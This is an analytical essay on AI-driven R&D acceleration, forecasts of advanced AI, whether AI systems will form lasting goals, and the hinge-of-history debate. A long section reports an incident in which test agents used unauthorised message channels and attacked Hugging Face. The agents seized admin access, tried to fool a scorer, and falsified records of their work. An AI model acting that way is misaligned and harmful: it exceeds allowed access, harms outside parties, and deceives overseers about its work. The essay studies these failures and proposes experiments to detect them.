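- In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time.
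- The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to running AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

By October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. An influential study in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. OpenAI's figure measures how much its staff use AI, not how much they gain from it.

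METR obtained better evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, by investigating the company for 11 weeks with access to private data and interviews with staff. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a rise from roughly 15 points a year to 29. On Epoch's scale, 15 points a year corresponds to about ten times as much computing each year, and 29 points to nearly 90 times as much.

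METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On that guess, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

People were still mostly directing the research and using AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that AI working entirely by itself would soon play a larger part.

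The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. With different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The higher overall estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

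Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers advance faster. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look successful. The report is still much stronger evidence than the company's own surveys, because METR examined the private data and published its own conclusions.

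Faster progress does not necessarily sustain itself. Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI would keep improving at an accelerating pace if developers stopped adding researchers and computing. In their model, the answer depends on the product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research per ECI point × response of the ECI to better software > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of the index at 6.5, because 2.7 times as much computing goes with a rise of 6.5 points. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

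To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain per point was

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is below 15%, and they think the fourfold figure is too high. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

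The October figures do not clearly change that result. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gain about seven points in three months. If staff productivity doubled in that time, it rose by about 10% per point, below the 15% threshold. The comparison is rough, because staff rated their own work and the threshold applies to research as a whole, including experiments. But it shows that a company can make progress twice as fast without its acceleration becoming self-sustaining. METR measured a company that was still adding computing power, whereas the model holds computing power fixed.

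Cunningham and colleagues also consider how the process could stall. AI may quickly find the easy improvements in software and leave the hard ones, or new methods may need larger computers before they work well. AI could also become very good at problems with checkable answers but stay poor at others. In that case, research on AI software would speed up more than the economy.

### The forecasts side by side

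METR's report strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead warned that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any would. They therefore began to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

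*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that all its authors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave an arrival date of July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027, while self-reported gains in productivity gave mid-2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the versions that matched METR's estimate for November.

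Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The main model had also just failed an important test. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. If METR's estimate is right, the failure is a reason to expect earlier dates, but also to trust the model's exact dates less.

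In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Erdil and Barnett gave much later dates in an Epoch AI podcast recorded in about spring 2025. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years until economic growth exceeded 5% for a couple of years in a row, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years.

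| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 50% by 2055 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | About 50% by 2060 |
| Erdil | About spring 2025 | AI able to do any job that people could do remotely | About 2055 |
| Erdil | About spring 2025 | Growth above 5% a year | About 2060 |
| Barnett | About spring 2025 | Growth above 5% a year | 2035 to 2040 |
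| Barnett | About spring 2025 | Growth above 30% a year | About 2045, perhaps slightly later |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |

The central dates in the table range from 2027 to about 2060, but they refer to different milestones. Barnett expected AI capable of driving growth of 30% a year within 10 to 15 years, but thought the growth itself was about 20 years away or slightly more. The choice of milestone therefore changes his forecast by five to ten years, and it changes Erdil's by about five. Even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run, Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would become that fast.

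The disagreement about AI itself is larger. Erdil and Barnett were 20 to 25 years apart on the same question about growth. Erdil's forecast for AI that could do any remote job is also more than 25 years from the forecast in the last row, for AI that could automate all white-collar work, although the two kinds of AI are similar. Differences in definition probably explain less than a third of the full range.

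Some of the remaining gap may exist because people made their forecasts at different times. Between late 2023 and early 2025, Erdil reduced his estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30. The main reason was that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He gave less weight to AI's success in mathematics, because mathematics is only one of many things that new technology needs.

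Erdil expected later dates mainly because AI had improved much less at carrying out plans and adapting when they went wrong. He thought these skills might be difficult precisely because almost everyone has them. Evolution has had a long time to perfect the abilities people need to survive, but not the ability to play chess. People can differ enormously at a skill that evolution did not perfect. For example, taking a chess program from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion took about 100,000 times as much computing. Assembling furniture may be harder for a machine than chess, even though most people can do it.

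His example of poor planning was a Claude model that took about 72 hours to get through a cave in a Pokémon game. That example is out of date because AI has since become much better at long computer tasks. But METR's finding that AI could not design a useful test supports his broader point that success at well-defined problems can give a misleading impression of overall ability.

Forecasters also differ about whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary global slowdown, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. If developers did slow down, advanced AI could arrive well after 2027 even if the forecast was right about the technology.

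### What would change the forecasts

The prediction for 2027 will be easier to test than most claims about the long-run future. If METR returned to Anthropic in late 2027 and found that progress was still only twice as fast as before October 2025, the acceleration would not be compounding as the AI Futures Project expects. Later dates would also look more likely if AI kept failing at designing useful tests or choosing research directions, or if for another year its performance on OpenAI's real research tasks improved much more slowly than METR's trend.

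Sceptics would have to adopt earlier dates if METR's staff started to use tests that AI had designed. The evidence would be even stronger if a company halved its research staff and its models kept improving at the same rate. Cunningham and his co-authors have asked companies to publish how much computing power they use to run AI systems that do research, which would help outsiders see whether the gain per point had passed 15%. Erdil would probably give more weight to AI working reliably in ordinary jobs than to any result in mathematics.

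Karnofsky could be right even if these changes come late in the century. Even Erdil's date of about 2060 for faster growth is 40 years before the century ends. Arrival after 2100 would be likely only if progress stalled for decades, perhaps because computing stopped getting cheaper or investors stopped funding AI. The clearest technical evidence for such a late arrival would be an AI that still could not do a scientist's work after being trained with as much computing as Cotra attributed to all of animal evolution.

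## Will AI systems pursue goals of their own?

Of the three arguments, only the second-species argument requires AI to have long-term goals that conflict with ours, and Ngo is less confident that AI will have long-term goals than he is of any other step. The labour-substitution argument doesn't require AI to have goals. Karnofsky's argument would hold even if an AI that could do a scientist's work had no aim beyond the next experiment, though misaligned goals could determine whether people or machines shape what comes after this century.

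### Four meanings of "having goals"

People use the phrase for at least four different things. The table illustrates them with an imaginary AI that schedules operations in a hospital.

| Property | What the hospital's AI does |
|---|---|
| Acting over many steps | When a surgeon falls ill, it moves 40 operations, finds free theatres and tells the patients |
| Seeking a high score on the task | Managers rate it on waiting times, so it deletes patients from the list without treating them |
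| Holding goals across tasks | Months later, managers ask it to draft a budget, and it cuts cancer care to keep waiting times low |
| Wanting control | It stops managers from changing its instructions or replacing it |

An AI can have some of these properties without the others. A chess program plans many moves ahead but does not plan for the next game. An AI that only seeks a high score has no reason to continue once it reaches that score. A lasting goal, such as telling the truth in every conversation, may be harmless. An AI might seek control for only an hour, to get a password it needs to finish one job.

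The second-species argument depends on AI systems having lasting goals and a reason to take control. An AI that only wanted a high score could still do enormous damage, for example by shutting down a power grid to pass a test, but it would have no use for control after the test.

This distinction becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If a company asked an AI to maximise profit over 20 years, getting a high score on that task would itself be a long-term goal, and anyone who might switch the AI off in that time would be an obstacle. The danger therefore depends partly on what developers reward and what customers ask for.

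### Why training and demand may produce agents

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. On long tasks, this rewards persistence. A programming agent that gives up when a file is missing scores nothing, while one that looks for another copy may succeed. Thousands of such tasks could teach an AI to get around obstacles in general, without teaching it to recognise the ones people put there on purpose.

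Ngo suspects that he pictures AI as too human, but he argues in *AGI safety from first principles* that nobody can predict what a capable AI will do without considering its motives.

Customers also have reasons to want agents. A firm saves more labour with an AI that finishes a project than with one that waits for instructions after every step. Some people will want an AI that makes them money with as little supervision as possible.

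That last case worries even Drexler, the researcher best known for arguing that advanced AI need not consist of agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a hypothetical system with internet access that learns to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price would fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall.

### AI as a set of services

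Drexler nevertheless thinks that AI could become superhuman in every field as a collection of services. One system might translate documents, another might design bridges, and others might build new systems whenever someone needed a service that did not exist. AI systems could speed up AI research by doing many separate jobs, without any one system rewriting itself. Some of these services would be agents, but progress would not depend on them. Karnofsky's feedback loop could therefore run without an agent in charge.

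Drexler's main argument is that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued, as Russell does with his coffee robot, that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources. Drexler replies that this applies to goals without limits in scope and time. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and greater intelligence would not give it one. Gathering resources would only waste effort, so training for efficiency should discourage it. Drexler also points out that if almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, as Bostrom held, then very high intelligence can serve limited goals.

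However, a small goal can lead to a very large plan. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that a machine that had to play the best possible game of chess might turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answers that practical tasks come with limits on cost and time. For example, a customer would want a good move within three minutes. This is a good answer if the AI respects the limits, but an AI that sought only a high score might do better by breaking them.

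Drexler also doubts that AI systems would conspire against the people using them. A conspiracy is easiest when its members are few and similar, can see what the others are doing, and can succeed even if some refuse to help. It is much harder when the systems are many and varied and one honest critic can expose the plan. Drexler expects developers to prefer varied systems anyway, because they are better at catching one another's mistakes.

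He sees no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He also thinks people will probably build dangerous agents unless someone prevents it. But he argues that such agents would arrive after superhuman services, and that those services could help people control the agents.

AI has so far differed from his picture in that the same general model can translate, write software and work as an agent. But many of the jobs people give it are limited, so his argument about limited tasks could still be right.

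### Garfinkel's objection to the classic accident stories

In a well-known thought experiment, the owner of a paperclip factory tells a superintelligent AI to maximise production, and the AI takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Garfinkel (2018) points out in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* that in stories like this, one system usually becomes far more capable than everything else before anyone gives it a goal. But in machine learning, developers usually choose a goal first, or at least a source of feedback, and the system becomes more capable in response.

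Garfinkel added that most of this writing came before the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Machines had since learnt skills that nobody could specify exactly, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters. He saw no clear reason why human preferences should be much harder to learn.

Garfinkel developed the objection in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), using the example of a simple thermostat. It contains a metal strip that changes shape as it warms and cuts off the current. The strip makes the thermostat both behave as if it is trying to keep the temperature steady and able to do so, and nobody adds the goal afterwards.

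If engineers train a house-cleaning robot in simulation and reward it only for removing dust, it may throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions. Nobody would want to use it, so the engineers would first have to teach it what people care about, perhaps by rating its behaviour or letting it learn from a human cleaner. Until they could do that, they wouldn't have a capable cleaning robot. Garfinkel concludes that if it is hard to give AI suitable goals, useful AI will also take longer to develop. There is then less reason to fear that AI will become immensely capable before people solve the problem.

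He also criticises the inference that AI will probably be destructive because most possible goals are. If an aeroplane had 100 windows that could each be open or closed, only one of the 2^100 possible arrangements would have every window closed. Aeroplanes still fly with their windows closed, because engineers build them that way. Similarly, we can infer little from the number of dangerous goals unless we know which goals training tends to produce.

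There are three main replies, all of which Garfinkel discussed with Lempel and colleagues:

- Some mistakes are hard to see. An AI that planned cities might appear to want what a good planner wants, while the faults in its plans took years to emerge. Garfinkel calls this an "unhappy valley", in which an AI is good enough to use but not good enough to trust.
- Someone might want a destructive AI and continue training it after everyone else would have stopped.
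- An AI might behave well in training but pursue a different goal in new conditions. It might even hide that goal until it was safe to act. Garfinkel said that he did not yet properly understand the argument for this.

Garfinkel's objection works well against the paperclip story, but it doesn't show that training will produce the goals developers intended. Training ability and goals together can make the problem worse. If an AI cheats on a test and receives a high score, training can make it both better at cheating and more inclined to cheat.

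Like Collier, Garfinkel expected that if progress was gradual, people would see smaller failures before catastrophic ones. OpenAI had one of these smaller failures in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Each agent had to obtain a hidden piece of data by using one particular weakness in a program. Its instructions said that other methods would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the required way, so the task was impossible for many of the agents.

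The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had records from about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model OpenAI called "highly persistent". The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

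Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct answer to every task. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for using a forbidden method, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not read the records. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

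In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours, more than 90% took part.

Some agents also risked their own results to help the group. The others urged one agent to end its run early, although it still had a very large computing budget, so that they could learn about the scoring. It had already seen a forbidden answer and expected to fail, so it agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent planned a similar experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work, because it might have spoiled the agent's own result.

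At least 20% of the agents in the records were clearly interested in falsifying the account of what they had done. About 7% succeeded in places, although the investigators found only small, obvious tests. The agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most severe cases, an agent proposed a malicious code change and described it misleadingly.

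### What the agents were after

The incident leaves little doubt that AI can act over many steps. The agents divided up the work, set deadlines and gave one another the right to veto risky experiments. When it was active, one organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents adopted digital signatures after one accidentally impersonated another.

There is also strong evidence of score-seeking. The agents spent most of their effort making forbidden answers look legitimate, and their written reasoning repeatedly returned to the scorer. A reader of one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do that. This explains most of the evidence, but an AI that attacks an outside company to pass a test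 is dangerous even if it has no other goal.

The evidence for lasting goals is much weaker. Some agents volunteered to sacrifice themselves for the others, which would gain them nothing if they were interested only in their own scores, but many of them had little of their budget left or already expected to fail. One researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, and they may have treated one another's requests as instructions. Wanting fellow agents to pass the same kind of test is a broader aim than wanting to pass it oneself, but it is still far from a goal that would continue through unrelated work.

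The project did outlast some of the agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer then organised hundreds of others. Later agents rediscovered the board and adopted its signatures. Shared notes can therefore pass an aim from one short-lived agent to another, even if no agent has a lasting goal. Drexler warned of a similar effect, in which services that work together start to act like an agent.

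The agents also gained control of computers, including administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, but they seem to have wanted it as a means to other goals. The leading organiser hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, the organiser seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had a reason to continue. But this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

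All this counts against Drexler's expectation that limited tasks give AI no reason to gather resources. The test had a fixed end and each agent had a limited budget, yet the agents spent days collecting passwords and access. Minsky's example of a chess machine fits this behaviour better. The incident is weaker evidence against Drexler's advice on preventing conspiracies, because OpenAI's agents were nearly identical, could read the same board and did not need everyone to cooperate. But it does cast doubt on his hope that developers will naturally avoid those conditions.

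Garfinkel was right that people would see smaller failures first, but OpenAI did not prevent the larger one. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, erased the messages and let the experiments restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again the next day.

Score-seeking also matters to the most-important-century argument. An AI that fakes an experimental result may earn a high score, but it does not produce a new battery or medicine. If people had to check all its work, research would speed up much less than Karnofsky expects.

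This one incident is a limited basis for generalising. It mostly involved one model, in a hacking test that included many impossible tasks and had some safeguards deliberately turned off. The records were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. However, other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards, according to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Wijk and colleagues cite.

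### How to tell score-seeking from lasting goals

METR has argued that investigators should find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other conditions and whether particular training runs produced its behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigation covered neither question. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so Wijk and colleagues could not test it again.

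Experiments on similar models could help to separate the explanations.

| Experiment | If the AI only seeks a high score | If the AI has a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it that its result is final, but leave it with access to the computers | It stops | It keeps using the access or tries to preserve it |
| Let it help other agents when it still expects to pass | It protects its own result | It may give up its result if that serves the goal |
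| Move it to unrelated work with a different measure of success | It pursues the new score | It keeps working towards the old aim, even at some cost to the new score |

The experiment on helping others needs particular care, because training in teamwork could also lead an AI to sacrifice its score. Researchers could compare versions of the model trained with and without rewards for cooperation. If only the version trained to cooperate made sacrifices, they would have less reason to suspect a deeper loyalty among AI systems. But if an AI repeatedly tried to keep its access after several unrelated tasks, a desire for a high score would be a poor explanation.

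Positive results would be more informative than negative ones, because an AI with a lasting goal might recognise the experiment and behave as if it cared only about the score. Its written reasoning could help reveal this. In July the agents wrote openly about cheating and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning itself. If developers started rewarding AI for reasoning that looked innocent, they could lose some of the best evidence about its goals.

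## Can people alive now change the long-run outcome?

A developer's decision about how to train an AI could matter a great deal within a few years. Karnofsky's argument depends on the stronger claim that people alive now can make a foreseeable difference to what happens thousands or even millions of years later.

### Importance and leverage

In 2018, Garfinkel pointed out that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone a way to steer the result. He imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today. The man could have helped workers at a nearby mill, but it is hard to think of anything he could have done that would still have a predictable effect now.

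The Englishman lacked leverage. To have leverage, a person must be able to influence something that could go either way, and have reason to expect that the result will last and be foreseeably good or bad. Garfinkel notes that even a medium-sized war might have no effect on the long-run future, however terrible it was for the people who lived through it.

Ngo replied in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that AI could be easier to steer than industrialisation. He guessed that the transition would be faster, so fewer people would hold power while it happened, and their choices would matter more. A few governments and AI companies could perhaps agree on rules for AI in a year, whereas no committee could have directed the thousands of mill owners and inventors who industrialised England over several decades.

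But leverage also requires knowing which choices will turn out well, and speed leaves people less time to find out. Concentrated power also gives leverage mainly to those who hold it or have access to those who do. Ngo's reply is therefore a reason to think that somebody will be able to change the outcome, but not that most people worried about AI will be able to, or that they will know how to improve it.

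AI Impacts includes ease of influence as a separate premise in its version of the argument from large impacts, and suggests treating it as a quantity. If one problem matters ten times as much as another but an hour's work has only a hundredth of the effect on it, the hour is better spent on the smaller problem. Comparing problems by size is enough to show that nobody should spend half an hour choosing jam, but it helps much less in choosing between AI and, say, better political institutions, since both are enormous and one person's effect on either is likely to be tiny.

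Historians could test how rare leverage has been by looking for people who tried to shape events centuries ahead and succeeded. The founders of the United States are among the best candidates. John Adams predicted that the new American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and thought it vital that they begin right. The founders did shape the distant future, though not always in ways that people now would welcome. Their constitution is still in force after more than two centuries, but it also protected slavery until a civil war ended it.

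### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous and decisive period that humanity will survive if it acts wisely. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is probably false, at least in the sense that matters for decisions. He measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do if they spent a fixed amount of resources then rather than investing them. By this measure, a hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to shape the whole human future would not have been influential, because she could not have known what to do.

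MacAskill starts by treating each of us, with no other information, as a random draw from everyone who may ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, about the same as winning a lottery. If humanity settled even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people, and the chance would fall to 1 in a million trillion.

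This starting probability is called a prior, and evidence can raise it. The rule is

new odds = prior odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose the prior probability that this century is the most influential is 1 in 10,000, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. If the evidence is 1,000 times more likely in the most influential century than in one that isn't, the odds become 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 9%. With a prior of 1 in a million, the same evidence raises the probability to only about 0.1%.

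| Prior | Evidence 3 times likelier | Evidence 100 times likelier | Evidence 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A good clinical trial whose result is only just statistically significant provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill describes the case for a hinge as informal arguments about the future that few outsiders have examined closely, and he sees no reason to give them more weight than such a trial.

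He also thinks the conclusion should make people suspicious of their own reasoning. If someone deals a supposedly shuffled pack of cards in perfect order, it probably wasn't shuffled. Similarly, a person who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history has probably made a mistake. Others have thought the same about their own times. The philosopher Li Si, for example, told the ruler of Qin that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

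An earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), estimates how misleading such impressions are. If people in just one of the past 100 centuries had equally strong reasons to think they were at the hinge, and were wrong, the present evidence would be at most about 100 times more likely at a real hinge than at another time. One is a cautious count, because early Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars are all candidates. A factor of 1,000 would be difficult to justify from only 100 centuries of history. MacAskill put his own probability of being at the hinge between 0.1% and 1%, and called the figure very unstable.

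Some of the evidence is more systematic now than when MacAskill wrote. METR's measurements of AI progress support the claim that powerful AI is coming soon, but they are only indirect evidence about influence. Even excellent figures on steam engines would not have shown the Englishman in 1780 how much he could influence the long run. A study of how often people have overrated or underrated new technologies would test MacAskill's argument more directly. He asked for one in 2019 because he had only anecdotes.

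### Choosing the prior

The table shows how much depends on the starting figure. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that MacAskill's figure is far too low. If a dictator locked in a permanent set of values in 2100, for example, no later century could do so. Earlier centuries should therefore get a larger share of the probability.

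Ord illustrates this with a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1/(n + 2)

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If each were equally likely to be the most important, the chance that it is this one would be roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lives rather than years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance rises to about 5%, or half that on a variant he likes better. He thinks the available evidence could easily bring it above 10%.

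MacAskill objects that by the same rule, the first person ever born should have thought it 50% likely that nobody stronger would ever live. The answer also changes if the count begins with the first mammals or the first cities. Ord replies that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later. He adds that MacAskill's prior makes extinction or lock-in in the next century look almost impossible before anyone has examined any specific danger.

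Ord has the stronger argument about whether a decisive event could come soon. But such an event would make this century influential only if people could affect it, and his rule gives no information about whether they could.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a different problem with MacAskill's claim, which assumes that humanity will go on to have an enormous population. If people knew that, they would have no need to prevent extinction this century, but Parfit called the period decisive because humanity might not survive it. Mogensen therefore allows that the future may be short.

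Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when he wrote are the last. In that case a million of them are one in 7,700, so the prior is at least

0.10 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

This is more than ten trillion times as high as one in a million trillion. Most of the increase comes from futures in which we are among the most influential people left because hardly anyone comes after us. But evidence favouring a hinge by a factor of 1,000 would still raise the probability only to about 1.3%. Mogensen's correction shows that a vast expected population does not make a hinge almost impossible, but the correction does not show that a hinge is likely.

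In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Karnofsky admits that his view of our position sounds suspicious, but argues that the alternatives do too. Even if humanity takes 100,000 years to start spreading through the galaxy and then lasts for ten billion, everyone alive before the expansion lives in the first 0.001% of human history. Anyone who rejects every claim that we are in a special position would have to reject this slow scenario too, and predict that humanity will never expand.

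If the hinge were certain to fall in one of the 1,000 centuries before such an expansion, and each were equally likely, the prior for ours would be 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's treatment of economic growth leads to a similar figure. Like Karnofsky, he accepts that growth this fast can last for at most about 10,000 years. He also accepts that someone who gives a 10% chance to the hinge falling in a period of such growth should give at least 10% to those years. Spreading 10% over 100 centuries again gives each a prior of 1 in 1,000. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 would then raise the probability to 9%, provided that it doesn't include fast growth, which the prior already takes into account.

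Even this comparison may be too broad for someone deciding what to do, because people can't send money to the past and few could reliably send it more than 1,000 years ahead. Splitting the probability evenly across the next ten centuries would give this one 10%. MacAskill acknowledges that the narrower claim is much more plausible, but replies that early position and fast growth would make the next few centuries about as special as ours.

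### Will later people know better?

MacAskill has another argument that does not depend on a prior. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew from straw. He could not have prevented an asteroid impact, and he probably accepted slavery. If he had wanted to improve the long-run future, he would have done better to pass his money to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true, to a lesser degree, of people in 1920 and 1970. Knowledge is still growing, so people in 2200 will probably be more influential than we are.

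Mogensen finds the line between spending and investing too unclear to support this argument for waiting. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing but seems to count founding a religion as spending, although both work by changing what later people value. The comparison with the past also ignores how ways to invest have changed. People in 1600 had fewer good ways to spend money than we do, but they probably had worse ways to invest it too. If both improve at the same rate, the trend gives no reason to wait.

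Waiting also makes sense only if later people will still be able to act. A better-informed person in 2200 could do little if a permanent dictatorship had begun in 2100. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for problems that will stay open, such as how to weigh the interests of future people, and weakest for any decision that AI might settle soon.

### What keeps societies changing

Lock-in is the main reason to think a decision about AI could last. In a later post on the weak points of his series, Karnofsky expands his list of the causes that have kept societies changing and argues that advanced technology could weaken most of them.

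| Cause of change | How it works now | What advanced AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | Rulers die, and much changes when heirs or allies take over | Let rulers live indefinitely, perhaps as digital people |
| New generations | Children grow up with different values | Keep the same population, or control who joins it |
| Disorder | Governments cannot watch or control everyone | Make surveillance and enforcement almost complete |
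| Nature | Droughts and shortages upset plans | Protect supplies and reduce what a society needs |
| The search for improvement | Elected governments try to make life better | Achieve most possible improvements, leaving less reason to change |
| Rivals | Other societies can attack or threaten to | Possibly nothing, since the rivals would have AI too |

Rivals are the hardest to remove, as the blog Overcoming Bias objected. Karnofsky suggests that competition could still end if the first developer of PASTA gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead in a few months, if the great powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements were much easier to defend than to attack. The size of the leading AI developer's lead is some evidence about the first possibility. If rivals kept closing the gap within months, a permanent monopoly would be less likely.

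Karnofsky then describes three kinds of long-run future:

- Governments lock in whatever features of society they choose.
- Competition continues, but with a predictable result. The most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings take over most of the galaxy and do little except gather resources.
- Societies stay free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two outcomes.

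He argues that if this century decided whether the future would be locked in, purely competitive or free, it could be the most important century even if the result was freedom, because later events would otherwise have happened in one of the other two worlds.

This conflicts with his view that an open society will always have more chances to close, while a closed one may never reopen. If an open society had a 1% chance of lock-in each century, it would more likely than not close within 69 centuries, so keeping it open this century would postpone the decision without settling it. The third future would need a protection that is itself very hard to remove, such as an enforced ban on permanent rule.

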